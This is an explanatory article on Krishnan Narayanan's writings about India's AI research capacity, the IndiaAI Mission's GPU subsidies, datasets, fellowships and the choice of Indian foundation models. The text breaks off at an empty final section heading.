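# Krishnan Narayanan on Indian AI policy, governance and the IndiaAI Mission

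## Krishnan Narayanan's work and the Indian policies he comments on

Krishnan Narayanan is an Indian technology researcher and writer. He is co-founder and president of itihaasa Research and Digital, a small not-for-profit that studies how fields of technology develop in India. He is also a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and does research at its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). Responsible AI is the effort to make AI systems fair, safe, explainable and accountable to the people they affect. Since 2018 Narayanan has written about what India needs in order to develop AI and use it responsibly. His subjects include the supply of researchers and computing power, the choice of models, and the treatment of workers managed by apps. He has nearly always written with co-authors, so it takes some care to identify his own views.

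Over the same years, the Indian government moved from a strategy paper to a national programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Narayanan comments on that programme from outside, and neither of his institutions lists a government post for him.

### Infosys, itihaasa and CeRAI

Narayanan has an engineering degree from IIT Madras and a management degree from XLRI Jamshedpur. He spent 13 years at Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies. According to itihaasa, he sat on the management council of Infosys Labs, ran a global transformation programme with Microsoft, and worked with research clusters in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. He also founded a water start-up. His experience is in how large organisations adopt technology rather than in machine-learning research or law, which may partly explain why he has written much more about India's capacity to do AI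 than about the law that should govern it.

Itihaasa also has ties to Infosys. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder and former chief executive of Infosys, founded itihaasa and chairs it. Its management team consists of Narayanan and the chief executive, N. Dayasindhu, who spent a decade at Infosys. The advisory council includes the founder of the software company Mastek, a former finance chief of Tata Consultancy Services and a co-founder of Nasscom, the industry's trade association. These people helped build the Indian IT industry, so itihaasa is likely to look at AI with that industry's hopes and worries in mind.

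Its flagship project is a history of six decades of Indian IT, and Narayanan co-wrote a book on the same subject, *Against All Odds: The IT Story of India* (2022). He also co-wrote *Empowering India* (2023), which the Indian Academy of Sciences published. With the management scholar Venkat Ramaswamy, he wrote *The Co-Intelligence Revolution*, about how people and AI create value together.

AI is one of several subjects itihaasa studies. Its reports since 2018 also cover brain research, digital health, e-governance, quantum technologies and deep-tech start-ups, and two from 2020 deal with companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its first AI report, a survey of AI and machine-learning research in India, came out in December 2018. A report on the AI and data science workforce followed in August 2022. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, itihaasa published two short papers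 on generative AI, one on how India could use such tools and the other on the fair use of the data behind them. The most recent report, from April 2026, is about brain-inspired hardware. At itihaasa, Narayanan interviews people active in a field and then writes up where it stands and what it lacks.

His work at CeRAI is closer to current debates. CeRAI's profile page *Krishnan Narayanan* lists sixteen publications from 2024 to 2026, all co-written. Six, with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads IIT Madras's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, deal with AI education, AI safety and whether India should build its own large AI models. Three of these appeared in The Times of India, two in The Indian Express and one in the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra. Another three publications, with Omir Kumar, are about the future of work and gig workers, the drivers and couriers who get their jobs through an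 app. The remaining seven are newsletter posts with Ramaswamy on learning and education.

None of the sixteen titles mentions the IndiaAI Mission (the government's AI programme) or the government's 2025 governance guidelines. But two of his five research projects at CeRAI are labelled "Governance/Regulation". One is on AI in higher education, and the other compares risky uses of generative AI in richer and poorer parts of the world. He shares both with several colleagues.

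### Whose view is it?

Narayanan endorses the arguments in the articles he co-writes with Ravindran. Outsiders can't tell which of them drafted which sentence, but for most purposes this doesn't matter. It is harder to know whether Narayanan agrees with what Ravindran says or does without him.

Ravindran also gives interviews without Narayanan, and he sat on the committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up in July 2025 to draft India's AI governance guidelines. The guidelines are a compromise among the committee's members, so they can't be read as a longer version of the two men's joint newspaper articles. Neither of Narayanan's biographies lists him as a member of the committee. Where a joint article and the guidelines agree, Ravindran may have carried the idea from one to the other, or both may have drawn on what most people in Indian AI policy already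 thought. Such agreement is weak evidence that Narayanan influenced the policy, and it doesn't show that he supports the rest of it.

The two men work closely together. The Wadhwani School and itihaasa set up the Co-Intelligence (COIN) Network, a group that promotes cooperation between people and AI, and CeRAI's *COIN Network* names Ravindran among its 21 fellows. They probably agree about a good deal that neither has put in print, but attributing any of those unpublished views to Narayanan would be a guess.

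The same caution applies to his colleagues at itihaasa. Dayasindhu has written on AI with Rishikesha T. Krishnan, the director of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore (IIMB). IIMB's *India can and should take proactive steps to establish a base* summarises their Times of India article, in which they observe that the United States, and to a lesser extent China, lead in the most capable general-purpose models. They worry that India could one day lose access to these models, and they want decisive steps to build a base at home. According to IIMB, they also wrote an Indian Express article on an "India AI Applications Stack". Only Dayasindhu and Krishnan signed these articles, so they do not necessarily represent the position of itihaasa or Narayanan. Narayanan has addressed much the same question under his own name with Ravindran.

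Unsigned itihaasa reports fall somewhere in between. As one of itihaasa's two managers, Narayanan presumably helped write many of them, and at the least he allowed their publication. But they are institutional texts, so it is safer to attribute their claims to itihaasa. Its publication list even includes a 2023 paper on higher education that sets out Gopalakrishnan's personal perspective.

He is also easy to confuse with two other men. S. Krishnan is the secretary of MeitY, the ministry's most senior civil servant, and speaks for the government. In *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, he told the Washington think tank CSIS that the ministry sees itself "primarily as a promoter" of the sector. Srinivas Narayanan is a vice president of engineering at OpenAI. ThePrint's *What's stopping India from building its AI models* quotes him as saying that the pace of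 change "should not prevent innovation". He was speaking at an IIT Madras alumni event, with Ravindran beside him. Krishnan Narayanan is a past president of the IIT Madras Alumni Association, so a hurried reader could easily mistake one for the other.

### Four terms

Much of the Indian debate depends on the difference between building an AI model and adapting one. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best known. A computer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training them is very expensive. Small ones can still be useful. In November 2026 the IndiaAI Mission released Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, whose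 names indicate roughly two and five billion parameters. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) quotes the developer as saying that they can run on a mobile phone without a cloud connection.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital group, for example, might fine-tune another developer's model on medical notes in Tamil. This costs a small fraction of what training a model from scratch would, but the hospital group inherits whatever the original developer put in or left out and has to accept the developer's terms of use.

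Both kinds of training run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed these chips to draw images, but a GPU does many simple calculations at the same time, which training a model also requires. Nishant Sahdev compares the GPUs to a stove and the data to ingredients in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Users who can't afford to buy the chips rent them, so Indian officials quote prices in rupees per GPU-hour.

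India's contribution to this vocabulary is digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems on which others can build services. The usual examples are Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payments system that lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another instantly. The state ensures that these systems exist, and companies compete to build on them. Indian officials like to present AI policy in the same terms. Telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) summed up the IT minister's plans for the mission's next phase as a "UPI-style playbook".

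### The policies, from 2018 to 2026

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. It set a direction but did not create a programme on the scale of the later IndiaAI Mission. In *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, Jibu Elias traces policy from that document onwards and describes the next few years as fragmented. By 2020 India ranked third in the world in academic publications on AI and eighth in patent filings, yet government, companies and universities often worked separately, without shared infrastructure. The first itihaasa report on AI research also dates from 2018, so Narayanan was writing about the country's shortages more than five years before the Cabinet approved substantial funding to address them.

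That happened in March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees). IndiaAI, a business division under MeitY, runs the programme, according to PIB, the government's Press Information Bureau. The Mission has seven pillars, which *Cabinet approves over Rs 103 billion for IndiaAI mission* lists by their official names:

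- IndiaAI Compute Capacity, which provides GPUs at subsidised prices
- IndiaAI Innovation Centre, which supports Indian foundation models
- IndiaAI Datasets Platform, whose main product is the AIKosh repository of data and models
- IndiaAI Application Development Initiative
- IndiaAI FutureSkills, for education and training
- IndiaAI Startup Financing
- Safe & Trusted AI

Under the last of these pillars, the Cabinet promised governance frameworks, self-assessment checklists for developers and Indian-made tools for responsible AI, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The pillars started with unequal funding. Sahdev cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre, which found that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the total.

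MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, about four months after setting up the drafting committee. They rely on existing law and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from 15 February 2026, wrongly presents them as a release of that month's AI Impact Summit, though its own references link to the November document.

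The government used the summit, held at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi, to show what the Mission had bought. The original target was 10,000 GPUs. By then, PIB reported more than 38,000, available to users at ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

In January 2026 Vaishnaw also said that the first phase of the IndiaAI Mission would end within five or six months and that a second edition with more money would follow, as Ajith Athrady reported in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. The timing was a little odd, because the Cabinet had approved the original budget for five years and less than two had passed. At the summit in February he gave more detail, promising more research and development, wider use of AI among small businesses and, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026), another 20,000 GPUs for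 the common pool. Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reported that in July, when the first phase was supposed to be ending, he again assured industry leaders, this time in Hyderabad, that computing capacity would grow.

As of early December 2026, the Cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase, and the 2024 Mission continues. In August, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that the government had chosen to support 20 foundation-model proposals. Twelve were for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. Another 237 projects had received subsidised computing time. In October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) still put the Mission's budget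 at ₹10,371 crore.

The government's budget has been steadier than its emphasis, which has shifted between building AI models and applying them. On 4 November IANS reported the release of the Dhīr models together with EKA-1, a model from the start-up Soket that covers English and all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution. S. Krishnan said that such models strengthen India's strategic autonomy. Two days later Vaishnaw told reporters that the country was "very focused" on becoming the world's "application capital". Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported this remark along with his news that officials were finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU. The Mission's newest scheme funds applications. On 1 December it opened a second competition for AI tools in cancer care, with grants of up to ₹50 lakh (five million rupees) each for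 up to ten teams, according to Prokerala's *IndiaAI Mission launches CATCH 2.0 to spur AI-driven cancer care solutions* (2026).

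## Researchers, computing power and data

Narayanan's first work on AI policy was about research. Itihaasa Research and Digital's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018) draws on interviews with 25 researchers. They said the field had some excellent people but too few of them, too little computing power and poor data.

The report makes six recommendations: more doctoral students, national computing infrastructure, Indian datasets and challenges, centres of excellence, "grand challenges", and closer links between laboratories and start-ups. It names no authors but lists Narayanan and Dayasindhu as contacts. Their 2019 magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence Research in India*, also mentions six recommendations for AI research in its abstract, presumably the same ones. It therefore seems fair to treat the six as Narayanan's own, though many of the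 details in the 2018 report are interviewees' suggestions that itihaasa passed on.

### Who the 25 researchers were

Itihaasa estimated that India had only 50 to 75 principal investigators in AI, meaning researchers who lead their own projects, so 25 interviews is a decent number. The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 25 entries in the interview list are academics who worked at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), an IIT or one of the similar institutes for information technology. They would have been among the first to receive new fellowships, GPUs and research centres. Two were from IIT Madras, including Ravindran. The report presents an IIT Madras centre as a model and puts the cost of prototypes for Shakti, an IIT Madras processor project, at ₹250 million.

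Still, the report calls the interviewees' funding "adequate", and over 90% of the academics had received grants or consulting work from private companies. Many of the complaints were about smaller things. One interviewee said that a faculty member could spend no more than ₹300,000 on international travel over three years, and another that requests for travel money were due months before the conference. A third said the air-conditioning kept failing in the rooms that housed the GPUs. Gopalakrishnan, however, wrote in his foreword that he wanted India to raise its research spending from 0.8% to 3% of GDP.

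### Researchers

The report says that about 100 students a year completed AI doctorates in India, against 2,000 in China, but gives no source for either number. It also cites a count, based on LinkedIn profiles, of 386 people with AI doctorates in India and 413 in China. LinkedIn probably misses many researchers in China, so the gap was surely wider than that count suggests, but the ratio of twenty to one is not reliable.

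In the same LinkedIn-based survey, researchers in India had 44 papers at the top conferences, while those in China had 206 and those in the United States 3,017. India published many papers elsewhere and ranked third in the world for AI papers between 2013 and 2017, but its papers received only about 1.5 citations each on average, compared with 3.5 for British papers.

A laboratory needs five or six doctoral students at once to produce better work, itihaasa argued, and leading laboratories abroad have tens. Good master's students tended to go abroad or leave the field, and their projects went unfinished. The report proposed fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, and summer schools to interest undergraduates. It also proposed a special fund to bring academics back from abroad for at least three years, on the reasoning that students follow faculty.

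The government has taken up the fellowships. According to PIB, its skills programmes "are supporting" 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, though these figures look like targets. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, as ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). That is about 5% of PIB's total and fewer than four fellowships per institution. The minister gave a breakdown only for Tamil Nadu, where 32 of 162 fellowships went to doctoral students. If the rest of the country is similar, the Mission is paying for roughly 135 doctorates, which would be a real addition to the 2018 numbers but far fewer than the 500 PIB cites.

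The Mission has also approved 543 data and AI laboratories at vocational institutes and polytechnics in smaller cities. They teach useful skills such as data annotation (labelling the examples a model learns from), but they won't produce principal investigators. Narayanan returned to the subject with Ravindran in a 2025 Times of India article on educating AI users and AI creators. In those terms, the new laboratories do little to train creators.

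The effort to win researchers back seems to have achieved the least. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Anirudh Suri complains that the government recommends more AI courses in its strategies without asking why the best researchers leave. He also reports that nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but almost a fifth were staying by 2022. The IndiaAI Mission can't have caused this improvement because it did not yet exist.

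### Computing power

In 2018 each of the older IITs had 70 to 100 GPUs, by itihaasa's estimate, while Canada's national AI infrastructure had more than 3,000. Interviewees had heard of researchers at multinational companies using close to 800 specialised chips for a single paper. Without such hardware, they said, Indian academics could not compete at the top conferences in the more experimental parts of the field.

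One interviewee estimated the cost of equipping a typical university laboratory. A cluster of eight GPUs of the cheapest kind cost about ₹1.8 million. A laboratory needs 50 to 60 GPUs, or six to eight clusters, so the total is ₹10.8 million to ₹14.4 million. The report also gives a price of ₹250,000 per GPU, which would raise the total to between ₹12 million and ₹16 million. This difference of about a tenth matters less than the fact that a single laboratory needed 50 to 60 GPUs when an entire IIT had at most 100.

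NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy proposed AIRAWAT, a national supercomputer for AI that would run at 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second). Itihaasa endorsed the idea, guessed that the machine would cost tens of millions of dollars, and said India should also learn to design such systems itself.

The government built AIRAWAT at a state computing centre in Pune, and in 2023 it ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers. Whether it met the target depends on the precision of the arithmetic used to measure it. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at IISc, puts the combined peak of AIRAWAT and an older machine, PARAM Siddhi-AI, at about 410 petaflops in the lower-precision arithmetic that is good enough for most AI training. In the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, the pair sustains about 8.5 petaflops. NITI wanted a machine for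 AI, so the larger number is the fairer test, and by that measure the government exceeded its goal. This does not show that itihaasa had any influence, because itihaasa had taken the idea from the government's own think tank.

The IndiaAI Mission instead has private companies bid to supply GPUs. Users apply for time on them through a government portal, and the Mission pays part of the cost. In January 2025 the government announced that ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round. The number had passed 34,000 by May and, according to Singh's *India's AI sutras* (2025), reached the summit's figure of 38,000 by early November. It then stopped growing, and Sahdev still gave the same figure in August 2026, although PIB mentions a target of 100,000.

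Many users will pay more than the official price of ₹65 an hour. The Centre for Society and Policy lists rates of about ₹116 for ordinary GPUs and ₹150 for the best ones, which the maximum subsidy of 40% reduces to about ₹70 and ₹90. Both are far below the ₹325 or more that international cloud companies charge for a comparable chip. At ₹65 an hour, the ₹10.8 to ₹14.4 million that would have equipped a laboratory in 2018 now rents 19 to 25 much faster GPUs, day and night, for a year. The laboratory doesn't own the rented GPUs, but it also doesn't have to run the air-conditioning for them.

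GPU supply is no longer the obvious problem. In October 2026 a senior official admitted that "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare GPU time to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. In the next round, for another 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of time in advance and allocate it as people apply. This would move the risk of weak demand from the companies to the taxpayer.

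Figures on actual use are harder to interpret. By November 2025 the Mission had allocated 22,754 GPUs, about 60% of the total, to 194 users, including 62 researchers and academic institutions and 42 government bodies. It had committed ₹4.4 billion in subsidies. But a ministerial reply in August 2026, which ANI covered in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, said subsidised projects had been sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, which the whole pool of 38,000 GPUs could deliver in about ten days. That total is hard to reconcile with the earlier subsidy figure, because ₹4.4 billion would buy some 29 million hours even if the government paid the full ₹150 for each. The August total probably leaves out the companies that are training foundation models. Both sets of figures cover approvals, so they don't show how many hours users actually ran.

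GPUs are standing idle in India, even though its researchers had complained loudly about not having them. Paperwork may be part of the reason. Established researchers who pay the full price get up to 5,000 GPU-hours automatically, but anyone who wants a subsidy has to go before a committee. India may also still have too few people who can use the machines. The 2018 report listed researchers first and computing second, but the government funded them in the opposite order. Suri wrote in early 2025 that the emphasis on chips had come at the expense of talent, data and research. The weak demand since then is consistent with his criticism but doesn't prove it.

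The Centre for Society and Policy has nearly the opposite worry. Training one of the most advanced models can take 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs at once, and India has spread its machines across many institutions and suppliers. The centre wants a few very large clusters and longer-lasting subsidies. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, helped to fund its project. Both complaints could be correct, because a scattered pool of GPUs can exceed what the country's small projects need and still be unable to support its biggest ones. The government has ordered one larger system, with a capacity of about 1,100 petaflops, for a data centre in Delhi. Its separate National Supercomputing Mission, which serves universities and research institutes, had 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support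 AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

### Data

Sahdev would have spent the money on data instead of GPUs, because GPUs get cheaper every year regardless of what the Indian government does and are nearly worthless after about eight years. The 2018 interviewees also wanted better data. They told itihaasa that government datasets were unreliable and that departments recorded different things under the same heading. Foreign data was often a poor substitute. The report's example is a vision system for self-driving cars that works at about 80% efficiency in Western conditions but might reach only 40% on Indian roads.

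The researchers suggested that every researcher should pledge to share datasets with Indian colleagues for free. They also suggested that film and television companies could provide scripts and recordings for speech recognition, and that ordinary citizens could label examples. The report also mentions NITI Aayog's plan for a national AI marketplace, which would include a data market, and its repository of tools for Indian languages.

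One of the ideas was a law to "manage data availability for AI researchers" and make AI providers open up their data, especially their training data, so that others could check it for bias. These two aims need different rules, because an auditor can check training data in confidence without any right to reuse it, while a researcher who wants to train a new model needs that right. The report doesn't say who would get access, or how the law would protect trade secrets and personal information. It presents the proposal as one of several "interesting ideas" from the interviewees, which is weak evidence that Narayanan himself wants compulsory disclosure.

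India has not passed such a law. The government's November 2025 data protection rules require consent for the use of personal data, which restricts access. A draft National Data Governance Framework Policy comes closer to the first aim. It would create anonymised datasets for research from government and private sources, under a new data management office. In July 2026 the Centre for Society and Policy said the policy was still a draft and the office was not yet fully formed. Neither document would require a company to disclose its training data.

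India instead has AIKosh, the Mission's repository of non-personal data, some of it open and some available only to registered or approved users. It had 3,528 datasets in mid-November 2025 and more than 9,500 by February 2026, along with 273 models. The count is a poor measure of quality, because a dataset can be a small table or an archive of satellite images. The centre at IISc found that many important ministries had yet to contribute their most useful data in a form that a model could learn from.

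Citizens have contributed less data than hoped. Bhasha Daan, a government campaign that asks volunteers to donate samples of their speech, had collected fewer than 80,000 usable samples, although India has more than a billion potential donors. The centre suggests that people need lasting incentives to take part. Another of the 2018 suggestions, computer-generated "synthetic" data, has been put to use. Suri reports that the start-up Sarvam relied on it because it could not get enough good Indian data.

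The government may now try something closer to the shared access that the interviewees wanted. In July 2026 Vaishnaw said it was considering a pilot "data trust" at IIT Hyderabad, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). Industry representatives had suggested the trust, which would securely store datasets from particular industries and let researchers and companies use them under fixed rules.

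### Centres, challenges and start-ups

The last three recommendations are about how researchers work together. Itihaasa found that an institution rarely had more than a couple of academics working on the same problem, and that few academics did both theory and practical building. It proposed centres of excellence spanning several disciplines, and included the humanities because biased AI systems raise ethical questions. Its model was the Robert Bosch Centre at IIT Madras, which had 24 faculty members from eight departments.

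NITI Aayog's design had one set of centres for basic research and another to turn the results into products. Itihaasa described this two-tier structure and proposed an alternative in which each centre would do both kinds of work, organised around one or two grand challenges. Itihaasa's design avoids having to hand discoveries over to another institution, but a centre with a product to deliver could neglect basic research, which NITI's separate centres would have protected.

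By August 2026 the government had approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and territories, and work on 22 of them had begun. Suri had recommended four to six, each with enough money to pay internationally competitive salaries. The number of approved centres is about the same as the number of principal investigators India had in the field in 2018. The field has surely grown since, but it is hard to see how each centre could assemble a team like the one at IIT Madras. The centres may do more to spread AI skills to the states than to advance research.

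Grand challenges were supposed to give scattered researchers a common goal. The report's example is the series of races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Veterans of the winning teams later formed the core of Google's self-driving car project. DARPA kept returning to one very hard task, whereas the Indian government has spread its efforts across many problems, which is a different policy from the one itihaasa proposed. The government has run 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, which led to 62 prototypes and 20 working systems in public bodies. Those systems are worth having. It has also collected 762 problems from 62 ministries and departments that AI might help to solve, but with no date for turning them into projects, according to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions*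 (2026).

The recommendation on start-ups responded to India's poor record of turning research into products, which the report calls the country's "Achilles' heel". About 40% of the interviewees already worked with start-ups or had them growing out of their laboratories. Itihaasa thought start-ups were probably the quickest way to get research into use and might persuade some students to stay in India. It wanted stronger university incubators and more private investment. The Mission now has a pillar for start-up finance, and 55 of the 194 users of its GPUs in November 2025 were start-ups or small firms. Companies that build foundation models with its support keep the intellectual property. The published figures do not show how many of these firms came from university laboratories.

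## Which AI models India should build, and what should be shared

India has more GPUs than its researchers are using, so deciding what to train on them is more pressing. In 2025, Narayanan and Ravindran wrote about which models India should build in three articles that CeRAI lists on Narayanan's profile: "AI models for India" in Shaastra, "After DeepSeek: For India, time for the AI leap" in The Indian Express, and "Should India build its own AI foundation models?" in The Times of India. Broadly, they want India to build its own models for its most sensitive work, use foreign ones elsewhere, and start small.

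### DeepSeek and the rush to build

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Its final training cost $6 million and used 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *After DeepSeek*, a summary of the Indian Express article by Vision IAS, a company that coaches candidates for civil service exams. NITI Aayog (2025) took this to show that developers could build strong models with "significantly fewer resources than previously thought necessary".

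The government reacted within days. On 30 January Vaishnaw promised several Indian foundation models within eight to ten months, as Aryan (2025) reported in *India's foundation AI model in months*. The finance minister then raised the Mission's annual allocation from ₹173 crore to ₹2,000 crore, according to Dinesh Narayanan (2025), in *DeepSeek Shows Why Nandan Nilekani Is Right*. (Dinesh Narayanan is a journalist, and yet another person to keep apart from Krishnan Narayanan.)

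The $6 million figure made the job look easier than it was, because it leaves out the research that came before the final training. Ravindran made a similar point in an interview without Narayanan, *India Needs to Think About Its LeapFrog Moment in AI Research* (Jacob, 2025), where he said the Chinese government had begun investing in AI more than a decade earlier. Hardware can't have been India's only problem, since the first round of bids for the Mission brought in about nine times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used.

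### What Narayanan and Ravindran proposed

Ravindran and Narayanan, in *AI models for India*, want India to build foundation models for "critical areas like national security, healthcare, and governance" and rely on global models in less sensitive sectors. They thought the Mission's call for model proposals, which aimed for quick results within six to nine months, was "in the right direction" but only the first few steps of a longer effort.

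They don't explain how they chose the three areas. Presumably the reason is that the data is confidential and the state can't risk losing the service. That reasoning is convincing for defence, but healthcare includes appointment reminders as well as diagnosis, and a hospital hardly needs a sovereign model to send reminders.

It is also unclear what Ravindran and Narayanan mean by "build". For now, they advise developing small, specialised models, and they accept that the initial training "might still rely on larger global models". A health model made that way would be neither foundational nor sovereign as the control theorist M. Vidyasagar defines those terms. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, he reserves "foundational model" for one that its makers train from scratch on data they have curated themselves, and he defines a sovereign tool as one that India owns entirely.

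They argue for delay because collecting enough training text and making it safe for Indian use would be slow and expensive. DeepSeek needed more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train its base model.

The Indian Express article seems more ambitious. According to Vision IAS, it called for "mission-mode projects" to develop Indian foundation models, funded by government, companies and philanthropists. It also recommended installing DeepSeek's or Meta's open models locally and fine-tuning them on Indian data. The two articles are compatible if India adapts models now and builds its own later. But in Shaastra the authors don't say how to divide the money between adapting and building, which the Mission has to decide.

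### What adaptation can do

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it suits behaviour needed in every answer, such as the correct use of medical terms. It works poorly for facts that keep changing. For an organisation's own knowledge, Ravindran and Narayanan recommend retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model bases its answer on those passages, and its parameters stay the same. If a ministry changes the rules of a pension scheme, an official only has to replace the document. The method fails when the search finds the wrong passage or the model misinterprets the right one.

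Small models need less computing power, answer faster and use less energy. The authors also think a model with one narrow task is easier to control. They admit that small models often lack the nuance and reasoning of large ones, and they want research to close the gap. One method they mention is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation would still leave India dependent on foreign technology, because most of the large models worth imitating are American or Chinese.

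The financial case for small models is strong. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at more than $1 billion and defines small models as those with fewer than 40 billion parameters. A sales department's chatbot doesn't need a larger model. The main commercial danger is that foreign companies will add Indian languages to much better models. Nilesh Jasani, a fund manager, told the Taipei Times (2025) that such models would probably overshadow Indian adaptations. But a small model would still be useful where there is no internet connection or where data must not leave the building. According to IANS, ZenteiQ designed its Dhīr models for these uses.

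### Tokens and the Tamil word for "book"

Before a language model can process text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers compile the list from a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get their own tokens, while the tokeniser has to split many Tamil words into fragments.

Ravindran and Narayanan give the Tamil word for "book" as an example. It is *puttakam* (புத்தகம்) as the subject of a sentence, *puttakattai* (புத்தகத்தை) as the object and *puttakattin* (புத்தகத்தின்) when it means "of the book". A good Tamil tokeniser could split each form into two tokens, the stem *puttaka* and an ending. A tokeniser with no Tamil on its list may have to split the words into bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, *puttakam* has eight characters of three bytes each, so it would take 24 tokens, and *puttakattin*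 would take 36. The English word "book" normally takes one.

Most tokenisers do much better than this worst case, but the difference between languages still affects the price. A model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, and companies usually charge by the token. If a question takes three times as many tokens in Tamil as in English, it costs about three times as much to process. The model can also read less text at once in Tamil than in English.

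The paper is less convincing about meaning. It says that a token for "book" is unclear without the case ending, and that a model would find it hard to recognise a continuous action in Hindi if the tokeniser separated *khel* ("play") from *rahā hai* (roughly "is ...ing"). But the tokeniser keeps the ending as the next token, and language models learn how neighbouring tokens relate to each other. They already handle "is playing" in English, which is also more than one token. Splitting an ending into arbitrary pieces does cause trouble, because the model then needs more examples to learn what the ending means, and there is less Tamil text to learn from.

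Ravindran and Narayanan conclude that AI needs "language-specific rules". Developers could also compile the token list from a sample with much more Tamil and Hindi. Both remedies are easier to apply when training a model from scratch, because a developer who fine-tunes an existing model normally inherits its tokeniser. This is a good technical argument for building some Indian models from scratch, although Ravindran and Narayanan don't make it explicitly.

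### A "DPI for AI"

Ravindran and Narayanan also want the state to share what developers need, as it did with Aadhaar and UPI. Their "DPI for AI" would include datasets, computing power, training tools, software interfaces, platforms for labelling data, tests in Indian languages and a marketplace for fine-tuning. They also propose a registry of models, which is more a tool for oversight than a shared resource. The Mission already provides GPUs and offers datasets through AIKosh.

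PIB's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026) describes the existing systems as "interoperable public rails" for identity, payments and data exchange. Each bank that joins UPI makes it more useful to the others, because they all follow the same rules. Some parts of the proposal resemble UPI in this respect much more than others.

Benchmarks, or tests for AI models, are the best candidates for sharing. They are most useful when all developers report results on the same ones, and no company has much reason to pay for a test on which a competitor might score higher. The authors reject simple translations of English tests because they miss the nuances of native speech. Writing original tests would take a lot of work. One speech researcher told Shaastra that the Telugu of Visakhapatnam is very different from that of Anantapur or Guntur, so he collected recordings by district. He avoided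 imposing language labels, partly because a speaker of Angika might report speaking Maithili, a better-known language.

Datasets are also easy to share, since one developer can copy them without leaving less for another. Labelling platforms would help to produce more of them, with software guessing the labels and volunteers or paid workers correcting the mistakes. Shared data isn't always neutral, though. Under factual accuracy, the authors say that AI systems in India must respect the country's officially recognised boundaries. China and Pakistan dispute parts of those boundaries, so a model trained on the official map would be following Indian policy on a contested question. The government may have good reasons to require this, but building UPI didn't involve taking a position on Kashmir's borders.

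Computing power is the worst match for UPI and is more like subsidised electricity. Each additional user leaves fewer GPU hours for the rest, so someone has to ration them.

The fine-tuning marketplace would let developers find models to adapt. It could grow as UPI did, but it would have foreign competition from the start. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment of the Mission's model programme, cites Sarvam's model page on Hugging Face, an American site that already hosts open models from around the world. An Indian marketplace would need to offer something extra, perhaps lawful access to Indian health data.

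More of the government now talks about shared infrastructure. In December 2025 the office of its Principal Scientific Adviser recommended treating AI infrastructure as "a shared national resource", according to SFLC.in's *DPI*. *DPI* calls digital public infrastructure a "pipe dream" for inclusion and sovereignty. The governance guidelines recommend something different, which is integrating AI into India's existing digital infrastructure. Adding an AI assistant to a payments service, for example, wouldn't give a start-up any data or GPUs.

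### Infrastructure that learns

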